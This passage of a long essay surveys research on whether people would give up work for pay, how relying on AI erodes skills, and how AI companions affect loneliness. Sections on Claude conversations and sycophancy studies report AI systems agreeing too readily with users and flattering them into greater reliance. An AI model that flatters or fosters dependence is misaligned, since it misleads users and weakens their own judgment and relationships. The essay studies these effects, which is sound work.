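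|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | 33% | 90% of salary | 23% | 57% | 46% |
| Transactional | 26% | 80% | 14% | 46% | 39% |
| Community | 23% | 80% | 17% | 51% | 46% |
| Status-driven | 17% | 70% | 17% | 45% | 55% |

A slight majority of workers would quit for 80% of their salary, and about 75% would quit for all of it. A fifth would stay even if offered 120%. Low-income and high-income workers refused every offer at nearly the same rate (21% and 22%), so this fifth is not a well-paid elite in interesting jobs. Workers under 30 have the most future pay rises to lose but asked for the least, so holding out for those rises does not explain most of the refusals.

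The profiles understate people's interest in money. About a third of the classified workers gave their top rating to two or three motives, and Jacobs assigned them to whichever of those motives the fewest workers rated that highly, which was seldom pay. Many "intrinsic" workers therefore care about their salary as much as anyone. Jacobs gets similar results without this rule, but the survey doesn't show that three quarters of workers put something else above pay.

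His model of the choice is simple. The smallest payment that would persuade someone to quit is

T* = M + (N_W − N_NW) / α

where M is the salary, N_W is the value of everything else the job gives, N_NW is the value of what the person would have without the job, and α is the value of an extra dollar, which converts the difference into money. If someone would quit for exactly their salary, then N_NW must be at least as large as N_W. So when three quarters of workers say that they would quit on those terms, they are saying that, money aside, life without this job would be at least as good as life with it. Most of them like their jobs. They apparently like the alternative more.

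A sense of purpose adds fairly little to the amount people need to quit their jobs. Jacobs estimates that intrinsic workers need about 5.8% of salary more than transactional workers do, after adjusting for income, occupation and other differences, and allowing for the people who refused every offer. On an American salary of $60,000, that is about $3,500 a year. The average hides a minority who might not quit for any amount, but the auction stopped at 120%, so Jacobs can't distinguish them from people who would have quit for 130%.

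All of these offers were hypothetical, as Jacobs notes. Because the answers had no consequences, people could easily refuse an offer to show that they love their work, or accept one because they were having a bad day.

People who thought AI was likely to replace them asked for less money to quit, by two to four percentage points of salary for each standard deviation of perceived threat. Jacobs can't tell which causes which, since gloomy people might both expect the worst and settle for less. But it would make sense to accept a lower offer for a job that is about to disappear anyway. If that is why they asked for less, some of the willingness to quit is acquiescence, and it will grow as AI improves even if people don't like the idea any better.

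### What people do when they get the money

*The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply* (Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues, 2017) compared Swedish lottery players who had the same chance of winning but won different amounts. A prize of a million kronor (about $140,000) was worth nearly six years of a typical Swede's disposable income. It reduced annual earnings by about 5.5% of the average, working time by 1.3 hours a week and the share of people in work by two percentage points. The fall in earnings lasted more than ten years. Larger prizes seemed to have roughly proportional effects. If that holds for prizes of any size, even a prize equal to everything the average winner would have earned before retirement would cut earnings by less than a fifth.

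A guaranteed-income trial in Texas and Illinois found a somewhat larger response. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) compared 1,000 people on low incomes who received $1,000 a month for three years with 2,000 who received $50 a month. The payments raised household income by about 40%. Labour market participation fell by 4.1 percentage points, and recipients worked one to two fewer hours a week. For each dollar a household received, its other income fell by about 28 cents.

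In a German trial, people who got €1,200 a month for three years did not significantly reduce their working hours, according to WU Vienna (2026). But only 107 people got the money, so the trial could easily have missed a modest reduction.

Such results don't show that people want to work, though advocates of a basic income sometimes cite them as evidence of this. The recipients could keep the payment and earn a salary on top of it, so a lottery winner who stayed in her job may have loved it or just wanted more money. In Jacobs's auction, a worker who stayed had to turn down the guaranteed income, so once the offer matched the salary, staying brought in no extra money. This probably explains much of why three quarters of his respondents would quit for their full salary while hardly any lottery winners quit. The trials also lasted only three years, and few people would give up a career for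 temporary payments.

The Americans in the trial did not use their extra free time the way people tend to predict. In Jacobs's survey, around half said they would volunteer or care for others, and many planned to start a business or find other work, but the trial's recipients spent most of their extra time on leisure. Vivalt and colleagues could rule out even small increases in time spent on childcare or self-improvement. Recipients became more interested in starting a business but did not start more of them. The transactional workers may have made the most accurate forecast, since 79% of them told Jacobs they would spend their time on things like rest, hobbies and travel.

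The evidence on whether money makes people happier is mixed. In *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being*, Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020) found that winners of large prizes were more satisfied with their lives for over a decade, with smaller effects on happiness and mental health. Among recipients in Germany, life satisfaction rose by 0.42 standard deviations and stayed there, according to WU Vienna. Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues report that recipients also felt more autonomous, slept better and saw more of their friends. But in the American trial, well-being rose in the first year and then fell back to the control group's level. The Americans were poorer and the German group was tiny, so it's hard to say what explains the difference.

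Most of these people had a job as well as the money, or could look for one, so their satisfaction shows what income adds to a working life. Of these studies, only the refugee experiment compared money with work directly, and work did far more good.

### Quitting in a world that still hires

Everyone described so far made or imagined a private choice in an economy that still needed workers, which affects their answers in ways that are easy to miss.

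People who quit a job can usually return to work. Jacobs found that workers who were confident of finding another good job asked for less money to leave the one they had. Status-driven workers were the most confident and asked for the least, and more than half of them planned to keep working or start a business. They wanted the state to support them while they looked for something more impressive, so they were not agreeing to become irrelevant. That plan depends on employers or customers still wanting what they offer.

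Unpaid work has a similar weakness. A retired teacher who helps children to read is useful as long as they have no better help. If every child has a patient and brilliant AI tutor, she may still enjoy helping, but the children would not need her. Many of the intrinsic workers who would turn to volunteering and care expect to be needed there. People would still need them if AI made them only economically irrelevant, but not if it made them socially irrelevant too.

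Jacobs's formula makes the difference explicit. Suppose the translator who works from English into French earns $50,000 a year but would quit for $45,000 a year, because she could translate a novel now and then, teach an evening class and go back to the agencies if she got bored. Apart from the pay, life without the job is then worth $5,000 a year more to her than the job. Now suppose that AI also translates novels and teaches French, and that no agency would ever take her back. If this makes life without the job worth $20,000 a year less to her, she would need $65,000 a year to be as well off as she was at work. These numbers are invented, but the value of life without the job, N_NW, will always depend on what everyone else is doing, and a survey taken in 2026 measures it under 2026 conditions.

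Losing work could also hurt less if everyone lost it, because some of the misery of unemployment comes from being out of work while most other people have jobs. An unemployed man in a working society has nobody to have lunch with on a weekday, and dreads being asked what he does for a living. If nobody worked, his friends would be free and people would stop asking. So the surveys could overstate or understate how much compensation people would need, and there is no obvious way to find out beforehand.

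A government could hand out jobs instead of money. EconFIP's *Welfare for the 21st century* (2026) compares the German basic-income trial with a job guarantee that researchers have evaluated in Marienthal, the town where Jahoda studied what happened after people lost their jobs. Posner doubts that such jobs would help for long once machines did everything better. In Diplomatic Courier, he argues that people draw self-esteem from work partly because they believe society values it, and that if the American government had kept buggy-whip makers employed after the car arrived, their jobs would hardly be a source of pride today. The refugees believed that aid organisations needed their tallies. If they had learned that a drone was already collecting the same data, the job might have done them much less good. Hiding this from them would have preserved their feeling of being needed without making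 them needed, much as the philosopher Robert Nozick's imaginary experience machine gives people the feeling of an achievement without the achievement.

Posner's example is persuasive for buggy whips, which nobody makes for fun. It is less persuasive for activities that people value in themselves.

### Retirement, chess and Go

Optimists can point to large groups of people who do no paid work and don't seem to suffer from it. Posner mentions retired people, children, and the aristocrats of the past, who looked down on anyone with a job. The aristocrats are weak evidence because they had rank, servants and political power, so other people deferred to them every day. Posner also notes that the idle gentry in Chekhov's stories are bored. Children are growing into people whom others will need, and they are already irreplaceable to their parents.

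Retirement is a better example, because it happens to ordinary people and many of them look forward to it for years. The most telling evidence comes from people who were unemployed when they retired. *Changing Identity* (Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb, 2014), which used survey data that followed the same Germans over time, found that these people became substantially more satisfied with life when they retired. They were out of work both before and after, but once they retired, nobody expected them to have a job. If much of the harm of unemployment comes from failing to meet that expectation, a society that truly stopped expecting people to work could spare them that harm.

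Retired people still differ from people whom nobody ever needed. Most can look back on decades of work and feel they have earned their rest, and they may have grandchildren to collect from school. A 20-year-old who goes straight into retirement has none of this. It would be useful to know how contented people are if they never have to work in their lives, but such people are rare and mostly heirs.

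Chess and Go are the best evidence that people can keep enjoying an activity after machines surpass them at it. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the greatest Go players, in 2016. An ordinary phone can now beat any human at chess, yet the game has flourished, and Chess.com had more than 100 million registered members by the end of 2022. Professionals still earn money from chess because fans would rather watch people compete than watch engines that play far better. Players study with engines, and nobody seems to think this makes winning a tournament pointless.

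Chess is a problem for Posner's view. By his reasoning, chess players should be discouraged once a machine can play better and more cheaply, but millions haven't been. They want to improve and to beat people of about their own strength, and a stronger machine doesn't prevent either. This fits well with Granulo and colleagues' finding, since people who don't compare themselves with robots have no reason to give up when a robot wins.

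Players also still need one another. An engine can play at any level and at any hour, yet people still wait for human opponents. This is some of the most encouraging evidence that AI won't make people socially irrelevant, though engines weren't designed to be good company.

But chess was always a game. Hardly anyone relied on it for a living or for their place in the family, and a chess player was never needed the way a nurse is. The players most like displaced workers were the few at the very top, for whom being the best was the point. The Go champion Lee Sedol retired in 2019 and said that even if he became number one, there was an entity that could not be defeated. In Jacobs's terms, games seem to serve intrinsic and community motives very well even after machines outplay people, and they still offer status to anyone content to rank among humans.

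Games could therefore replace part of what people get from work, because they provide company, effort and a reason to improve. But they do not let people make their families better off, which is what mattered most to the men in the refugee camp.

### From compensation to acceptance

People who lose nothing overall may still resist a change because they think it unfair or don't trust those in charge to keep paying them. Jacobs's survey offers some evidence on how workers with different motives react politically.

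Transactional workers were the most pessimistic about what AI will do to their country's politics. In Britain, where the survey asked more questions, they were also the furthest to the left on redistribution and more eager than intrinsic workers to dismantle political institutions. A guaranteed income should satisfy transactional workers most easily, and they seem to want one.

The other three groups are harder to interpret. In every profile, people who thought AI would replace them personally were less pessimistic about its political effects, especially if they valued work for more than pay. Jacobs found a likely reason. Among workers who expected to lose their own job to AI, 44% of the intrinsic group, 48% of the community group and 54% of the status-driven group thought AI would still be good for the availability of work in their industry, compared with 23% of the transactional group.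 Many of these workers apparently expected to find another job.

Workers who expected AI to severely harm jobs across their industry were all pessimistic about its political effects, but the intrinsic and community workers were more pessimistic (0.98 and 0.96 standard deviations above average) than the transactional ones (0.84). So the workers who care most about the work itself seem fairly relaxed about losing one job but the most alarmed when they expect jobs across their field to suffer. Jacobs suggests that such losses, which welfare payments don't compensate for, may help explain why those payments have done little to stop automation from driving voters towards populist parties.

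The differences are small, and Jacobs stresses that they are correlations. People who already distrust the political system may expect the worst from AI too. No one promised these workers an income before asking them about politics, so even those who value work for its own sake may have been worrying partly about money.

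## Convenience: handing over one task at a time

The workers in Jacobs's survey weighed a whole job against a whole income. Few people will ever have to make that choice. Much more often, people can use AI to skip one tedious task, and someone who would refuse to become irrelevant may still do so.

People hand over a task for convenience when they want the same result with less effort. A father who asks a chatbot to plan his daughter's birthday party still wants a good party. If he came to prefer the chatbot's company to the party, his aims would have changed, and that would be seduction. The two can blur, because a father who never plans a party may stop caring how parties go. But convenience also leads people who find AI dull to hand over tasks.

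### How small savings add up

Suppose the French translator hates writing awkward emails, such as reminders to clients who pay late. Each one takes her 20 minutes alone or five with AI, so she starts using AI, and the clients still pay. After two years she is out of practice, and writing one alone would take her 40 minutes. Giving up AI would now add 35 minutes to each email instead of 15, even if the AI has not improved. She has also filled the spare time with extra work, and her clients now expect quick replies. The figures are invented, but going back will get harder whenever a skill fades faster than the need for it.

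She was right to use AI each time, at least by her own standards. But she never decided whether to be someone who can write a difficult email herself. Unlike the students who stayed on TikTok because others did, she could get stuck through her own earlier choices alone.

Many lost skills don't matter. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of people who lose the ability to navigate by the stars but gain GPS, and are just as able to go where they want. Losing a skill matters most when people need it to judge the machine's work. If the translator forgets how to write a tactful email, she may also stop noticing when the AI writes a tactless one.

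### Forster's Machine

E. M. Forster's *The Machine Stops* (1909) describes a world where this process is complete. People live alone underground in identical rooms, where they press buttons to get food, music and medicine and to see their friends. When Kuno asks his mother, Vashti, to cross the world and visit him, she doesn't understand why she should, because she can already see him on a glowing plate. The plate doesn't show subtle expressions, but people have long accepted things that are "good enough". Kuno realises that he has lost his sense of distance, and recovers it by walking up and down a railway platform until he is tired.

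Access to a place is easy to take away when few people go there, because few will defend it. In "The Machine Stops", hardly anyone visits the surface of the earth, so when the authorities abolish the respirators needed to breathe there, only a few lecturers complain. Even they give in after finding that a lecture on the sea is just as stimulating when they compile it from older lectures.

Then the Machine begins to fail. Sighing noises spoil the music and the bath water stinks. People complain bitterly at first, then get used to it. Their standards have fallen along with their skills, so bad service no longer makes them want to leave. When the beds stop arriving, people finally protest, but by then no one understands the whole Machine.

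The story is a weaker argument about convenience than it first appears, because the authorities use so much force. They kill babies who look likely to grow strong, and they threaten Kuno with expulsion to the surface, which means death. There has already been a Great Rebellion, and the rebels' bones still lie around the exits, so even in the story comfort alone did not subdue everyone. Forster's Machine also breaks down, which makes it easier to say what was wrong with relying on it than if it had never failed.

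### Advice that is always better

The blogger Scott Alexander (2012), in *Clarity didn't work, trying mysterianism*, imagined such a device in a short story known as "The Whispering Earring". The earring whispers advice to its wearer. The advice is not always the best possible, but it is always better than what the wearer would have thought of, and it aims at the wearer's own happiness. At first the earring advises only on major decisions. Later it recommends a breakfast, which turns out to be exactly what the wearer wanted. In the end it directs individual muscles through hisses and clicks that the wearer follows by reflex.

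A book records the lives of 274 wearers, none of whom regretted taking the advice. They usually end up rich and much loved, with large, happy families. But the priests who prepare their bodies for burial find that their neocortex, the part of the brain most associated with deliberate thought, has wasted away.

The earring's first words to anyone are "Better for you if you take me off." If the wearer ignores this, the earring never again gives advice about whether to wear it. It only advises the wearer on what to do next, and the wearer does better each time by listening. The translator's emails follow the same pattern, except that she got no warning.

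Alexander apparently meant the story to be about "the dangers of becoming too powerful yourself" rather than to attack gadgets. A reader quotes this later explanation of his in *The Whispering Earring (Scott Alexander)*, an online discussion. Another reader replied that technology gives ordinary people that kind of power.

### Whether the wearer loses anything

A spare earring should answer the obvious objection that the wearer loses her independence because she would be helpless if she lost the earring. In the story, she never does lose it.

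A better answer is that sometimes a person's aim is to do the thing herself. A LessWrong commenter on an essay defending the earring points out that if the chess champion Magnus Carlsen copied the moves of the engine Stockfish, "he will win more games, but he will play less chess". The earring could allow for this at first by telling the wearer to work out her own moves, but once it directs her muscles, she does very little herself.

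She might also lose her character. A reader of *sadly the whispering earring*, a blog post about relying on AI, argues that people could be happy without many of the traits that make them who they are. The earring would therefore keep those traits only as long as they made her happier. A sarcastic woman might be happier as a sweet-natured one, and by the time she was acting on reflex, she might not notice the change. Her aims would then have changed too, and the earring would no longer be just a convenience.

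Others think she loses nothing that matters. When Alexander posted the story, one reader wasn't sure they would care who was living such a good life, or how much of a brain that person had. Alexander replied by asking whether the reader would swallow a parasitic worm that would eat their brain, absorb their goals and then live the same life, only better.

*Contra The Usual Interpretation Of “The Whispering Earring”*, the essay that prompted the remark about Carlsen, makes the fullest case for the earring. It argues that if the wearer's neocortex has gone but she still loves her family and pursues the same goals, the earring must be doing what her neocortex used to do. If what matters in survival is that a person's psychology continues, as the philosopher Derek Parfit argued, it may not matter whether it continues in brain tissue or in a jewel. People already leave the muscle movements of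 speech to parts of the brain they are unaware of. The writer takes stimulants for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) and says they help him do what he already wanted to do. He suspects that people who object to the earring are treating effort as a good in itself, when it is mostly an obstacle.

One critic replied that something can achieve a person's goals better than she does without being a copy of her. The author answered that his pills improve his decisions too. But he approves of the pills even when he is off them, which is good evidence that they serve him. A long-term wearer can't take the earring off to judge it, because her own brain can no longer do the thinking. If the essay is right about where her mind has gone, her approval of the earring comes partly from the earring. The satisfaction of 274 wearers therefore can't settle whether they have lost anything, though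 this doesn't prove that they have.

### Where people draw their own limits

Readers who were tempted by the earring did not want it for everything. One was very tempted to use it for real-world tasks but not at all for a favourite video game. Another would wear it only until reaching modest financial security. Likewise, the workers Shao and colleagues surveyed were less keen to hand over tasks they enjoyed. Convenience appeals most when people want a result and don't care about producing it themselves, which is true of a lot of paid work but rarely of games like chess.

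Dentosal, who wrote *sadly the whispering earring*, used Anthropic's AI assistant Claude as a diary for a couple of months. Tasks that Dentosal had put off for years got done. Dentosal refuses on principle to have Claude write a post like that one, and doesn't yet trust any AI to perform well enough to book flights. Choosing between job offers falls between these two cases, and Dentosal would ask for feedback but keep some control.

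When Alexander's story first appeared, a reader proposed a stricter rule, which was to wear the earring for a day or two each week and take it off for a month if it ever gave advice without a plausible rationale. The rule is sensible, but it works only if the wearer can still recognise a plausible rationale, and that ability could fade.

Dentosal wonders whether using Claude teaches people to manage alone, as training wheels do, or weakens their ability to direct themselves, like a muscle that goes unused.

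### What happens to skill and effort

Studies of students suggest that practising with AI often prepares them poorly for working without it. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes a trial by Bastani and colleagues with roughly 1,000 high-school students, some of whom had unrestricted access to the AI model GPT-4 while practising mathematics. Access raised their performance in practice by 48%, but in an exam without AI they did 17% worse than students who had practised without it. The paper itself analysed millions of interactions on a commercial learning platform and found that generative AI reduced both the time students spent on problems and how much they learned from them.

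These students mostly failed to gain a skill, whereas the translator would lose one she already had. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) is closer to her case. In one of its experiments, 168 people answered reading-comprehension problems, 85 of them with AI help that the researchers later took away. Everyone did the last three problems unaided, and those who had used AI solved 76% of them on average, compared with 89% in the control group. They also skipped more problems. Earlier experiments with mathematics produced the same pattern.

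People don't lose the ability to read during an experiment, so the most likely explanation is that those who had just had help were less willing to try without it. That supports part of the mechanism, because people who give up sooner also practise less. But the effect could wear off by the next day. To show that experienced adults lose skills permanently, researchers would have to follow them for years and test them without AI.

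People can also regain a skill they have started to lose. Cars and lifts removed most of the walking and climbing from many people's days, and some of them took up running in response. People could likewise practise making their own judgments, though many might not keep it up, just as many people with gym memberships seldom go.

### What people hand over to Claude

Sharma and colleagues looked for signs of excessive reliance in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Several of the researchers work for Anthropic, which has an interest in making its product look good, but their results are not especially flattering.

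They count someone as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person's beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. This is narrower than the usual sense of disempowerment, since a person can see the world clearly and still lose all influence over it. They usually couldn't tell people's real values from a transcript, so they mainly measured the *potential* for each problem. They also looked for evidence that it had occurred, such as a user returning to express regret.

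| Kind of potential | What happens in the conversation | Conversations with signs that it occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | Claude confirms or supplies false beliefs | 0.048% |
| Value judgment distortion | The user lets Claude decide what is right or wrong | None found |
| Action distortion | The user hands over actions or decisions that depend on personal values | 0.018% |

Severe potential was rare. The most common kind, reality distortion, appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software development, which made up around 40% of use. So people hand over a lot of technical work, but worrying cases are more likely when the decisions are personal.

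Action distortion is the closest of the three to convenience. Some users repeatedly asked Claude what to say to a romantic interest, and it supplied the exact words, the emojis and how many hours to wait before sending. Some who sent such messages regretted it immediately, saying things like "it wasn't me". Reality distortion arose mostly because Claude agreed too readily with what users already believed, which has more to do with flattery than saving effort.

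In a separate sample of over 500,000 interactions that users had rated, for each of the three kinds, those with moderate or severe potential got a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Ratings were well below average where users had actually acted against their own values, probably because many were expressing regret. Most people don't rate their conversations, so those who do may be unusual, but the result fits the idea that handing over a decision feels good at the time and any harm shows up later. The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential also rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers couldn't tell whether Claude, its users or the kind of people who leave ratings had changed.

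The low rates are reassuring about single conversations but show little about gradual reliance. Someone who asks Claude one small question before every decision for three years might never have a conversation that looks severe, and the study would miss this pattern because it examined each conversation separately. The severity ratings are also rough. An AI model assigned them, and the researchers report that over 95% were within one level of a human's, which is a lenient test on a four-level scale.

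### When people turn down good advice

Professionals with good software often depart from its recommendations, even though following them would be easier. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (Almog, 2026) cites studies of hiring, radiology and pretrial courts in which people made too little use of AI's advice. Researchers call this algorithm aversion. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey showed in 2015 that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human forecaster after seeing both make the same mistake.

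People don't start out hostile to algorithms. In 2019, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found that people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person. This preference weakened when the alternative was their own judgment, and experienced forecasters relied on the algorithm less than lay people did.

These findings suggest that people accept a machine's advice most readily when they haven't seen it fail and don't consider themselves experts. If so, aversion to AI advice will probably decline, because better AI makes fewer visible mistakes and people who have left a task to AI for years have less reason to trust themselves with it.

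David Almog tested whether people also hold back because relying on AI may look bad. In July 2025 he hired 450 American freelancers on Upwork to sort 50 blurred images into categories such as "bear" and "oven". For each image, workers made a choice, saw an AI's recommendation and could then switch to it. They knew that the AI was right 85% of the time, and none of them did better on their own. A human resources specialist would score the workers, and those with higher scores had a better chance of a second job at double the pay. The specialist would see every worker's final accuracy and, for some workers, how often they had switched to the AI's answer.

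When workers' reliance on AI was visible rather than private, they switched on 26.2% of images instead of 30.5%, and their accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%. They gave up correct answers to look less dependent, even though Almog had told them that the specialist would judge only how accurate they were likely to be at the same task with the same AI. Telling workers that the specialist already knew about their strong record made no difference.

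To find out what workers feared, Almog let them choose a trait for him to praise in public feedback on their profiles. When the feedback would not mention how much they used AI, 11.9% chose confidence in their own judgment, compared with 25.8% when they expected it to be mentioned. Their fear was realistic, at least about how other workers would judge them. When returning workers scored other people's profiles, with money at stake for predicting accuracy, they penalised three extra uses of AI slightly more than one wrong answer.

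Concern for appearances makes people only slightly less likely to follow an AI's advice. When the AI disagreed with them, workers still switched to its choice more than half the time, even if the specialist could see them do it. Holding back did not make them better at spotting the AI's mistakes, and their results were about what they would have been if they had rejected some of its advice at random. The experiment provides little evidence about saving effort, because workers had to make their own choice before they saw the AI's.

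Fear of disapproval also limits people's use of AI only when others can see it. Nobody evaluates the translator on who wrote her emails, and people who fear disapproval can hide their use of AI instead of reducing it. Almog cites a survey by Ling, Kale and Imas in which university students under-reported how much they used AI. The disapproval may also fade. If relying heavily on AI came to look competent rather than lazy, concern for appearances would push people to hand over more.

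## Seduction: pleasure, attachment and artificial company

Unlike convenience, seduction changes what people want, through pleasure or attachment. Convenience can lead to seduction. Suppose a widower asks a chatbot how to cook his late wife's stew, finds the chatbot kind and starts talking to it every evening. After a year, he would rather stay in with it than go to the card game he used to look forward to.

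Argument can also change what people want, but it works by giving them reasons. If a neighbour convinces the widower that the other players cheat, he may go back once he learns that they don't. If he stays away because he enjoys the chatbot more, there is no mistaken belief to correct. An AI that makes the case for a political view is arguing in this sense, even if it is charming.

Seduction needn't be bad, and it can happen without anyone intending it. People come to love a spouse or a kind of music in much the same way, and few regret it.

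### Being needed less because of other people's choices

People matter to one another partly because they turn to each other for comfort, advice and amusement. Suppose each of ten friends phones another member of the group twice a week to be cheered up, so each also receives two calls on average. Then nine of them start taking half their troubles to a chatbot. The tenth dislikes chatbots and still makes two calls, but she now receives only one on average. Refusing artificial company doesn't protect her from social irrelevance, because if machines offer unlimited patience and affection, the people who use them will need everyone else less.

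AI may already be replacing some human contact among people who use it for purposes other than company. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for two weeks or one day. About 84% of them used ChatGPT mostly for productivity. Compared with the one-day group, the two-week group became slightly less lonely (by 0.10 standard deviations), saw people in person more often and felt better supported. They were still less lonely two weeks after the break ended. Some said they asked relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas when they would normally have asked AI.

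The effect was small, and 42% of the comments from the long-break group reported little or no change in their social lives. Mood and general well-being did not measurably improve. Participants also knew how long they had gone without AI, which could have biased their answers, and more people dropped out of the one-day group. But the researchers assigned the breaks at random, so the result is evidence of a causal effect. Asking your mother for a recipe is also a reason to talk to her, and people who ask a chatbot instead lose that reason without deciding that they want less of her company. Convenience is enough to cause this loss, but seduction would also stop people from missing the conversation.

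### The case that people would choose machines

The argument that people would come to prefer artificial company needs four premises:

1. Machines can supply what people look for in company, such as comfort and the feeling of being understood.
2. They can do it with less trouble than people, because a machine is always awake and never needs comforting in return.
3. People who get used to this will want more of it and less of one another.
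4. Few people care enough about whether their company is human to hold back.

If all four are true, many people will endorse their own social irrelevance, not just tolerate it, though like the wearers of Alexander's earring they will approve partly because of the machine's influence.

In a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice (Gault, 2026, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*). Among American adults who use the internet, 27% make significant emotional or social use of AI, according to Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* (2026). These figures don't show how many would choose AI over a person who was available.

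### Comfort that asks for nothing back

Talking to a chatbot relieves loneliness for a while. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) describes a week-long experiment in which participants were about a fifth less lonely after a session than before it. On four of the seven days, they were also clearly less lonely than a control group. The relief from each session tended to shrink as the week went on.

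In one experiment from *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), participants with a personal problem wanted emotional support from friends and relatives far more than from AI. But when other participants discussed their problems with an AI designed to agree with them, they rated it well above a neutral AI for emotional support and for making them feel good about themselves, though it was no more informative.

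Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three unlabelled AIs, one flattering, one neutral and one that challenged their views. The flattering AI was the one that 54.6% most wanted to continue with, while nearly half preferred one of the other two. People who chose the flattering AI tended to do so because it was easy to talk to and seemed to understand them, whereas those who chose the challenging one more often praised its objectivity.

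### Liking it less and wanting it more

Psychologists distinguish liking something from wanting it, since a smoker may crave a cigarette he barely enjoys. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested whether liking and wanting also separate when people use friendly AI. They adjusted a language model's internal activity to produce five versions, from cold and formal to very warm. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

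In the first session, participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had narrowed to 4 points, because people had tired of the warm versions and grown to like the cold ones. Participants felt less understood as the month went on, especially by the warm versions. Yet they became sadder when conversations ended, and this sadness grew faster among those with a warm version. At the end of the month, this group was about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future.

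Six points is a modest shift, and it is a shift in people's intentions, which may differ from what they later did. But the AI's manner changed what people wanted without any argument for the change. The month of warm conversation had no measurable benefit for their emotional or social health.

The average combines very different responses. About 45% of participants came to like and want their AI more, 18% came to like and want it less, and 14% came to like it more but want it less. The remaining 23% showed the worrying pattern of wanting it more while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues estimate that giving 23 people a warm AI instead of a cold one produces one extra case of this pattern. If the conversations are also about emotional matters, there is one extra case for every 11 people.

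People were most attracted to a moderately warm version of the AI, and the warmest version put some of them off. Commercial models released in 2025 were typically slightly less warm than the most attractive version, so a company that wanted to increase attachment would not have had to change much.

### Whether people withdraw from one another

The widower in the example stops going to his card game. Researchers have found less evidence of this than of changed feelings.

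*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, and randomly assigned them to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended topics. Participants who used it for longer ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for where they had started on each measure. This is a correlation, because participants chose how long to talk, and someone having a lonely month might well talk for longer.

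The randomised comparisons gave small and mixed results. For example, people assigned personal topics became slightly lonelier than those who could talk about anything, but less dependent on the chatbot. Across the whole sample, loneliness and time spent with other people both fell a little. No comparison group went without a chatbot, so the season could explain both changes.

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a trial that compared people with and without an AI companion. For three weeks, participants either talked to Replika, a companion app, or played word games. According to the summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), Replika had no overall effect on the 183 participants' loneliness or human relationships. With so few people, the trial could have missed a small effect.

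Flattering AI may make people less satisfied with human company before it makes them avoid it. In a three-week trial with 1,364 participants, Ibrahim and colleagues found that those with a flattering AI became nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask close friends and family. They rated their satisfaction with real-world social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 among those with a neutral AI, but they spent just as much time with other people. Their satisfaction seems to have been lower because the AI came close to making them feel as understood as their friends did.

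Perhaps people take longer than three or four weeks to withdraw from others. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, where people talk to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. At the second survey, heavier users spent less time with people in person, and those who spent less time with people had lower well-being. Gallup similarly found more loneliness among young people who used AI as a friend. Neither study assigned anyone to use AI, so neither can show whether it isolates people or attracts those who are already isolated. Both could be true, and lonely people who turned to AI and became lonelier would be hard to identify in either study.

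### The protests over GPT-4o

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model for over a year, with GPT-5. Many users protested under the hashtag #Keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 of their posts from nine days that month. About 27% expressed attachment to the model, and 13% described relying on it for practical things such as creative work. One user, who had a companion called Rui, wrote "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Another grieved that there had been no chance to say goodbye.

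OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users within days. OpenAI (2026) later said that some of them had needed more time to move their work to other models and had preferred GPT-4o's style. It retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026 with about two weeks' notice. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 original posts with the hashtag from August 2025 to March 2026, so the protest continued after OpenAI restored the model.

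These people had clearly become attached to an AI, and they fought to keep it. Seduction can therefore produce resistance, but to losing the AI rather than to the AI itself. A government that tried to restrict AI companions to protect human company could face some of the same anger.

It is harder to tell how common such attachment is. Lai's posts came from only 381 accounts, and people who post about a loss in public may exaggerate it or feel it more than most. By early 2026, only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on any given day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). That figure understates the model's appeal because only paying users could choose it, and 0.1% of ChatGPT's users is still a lot of people. But most users evidently moved to the next model without much fuss. They may not have been attached to any model, or their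 attachment to ChatGPT may have survived the change.

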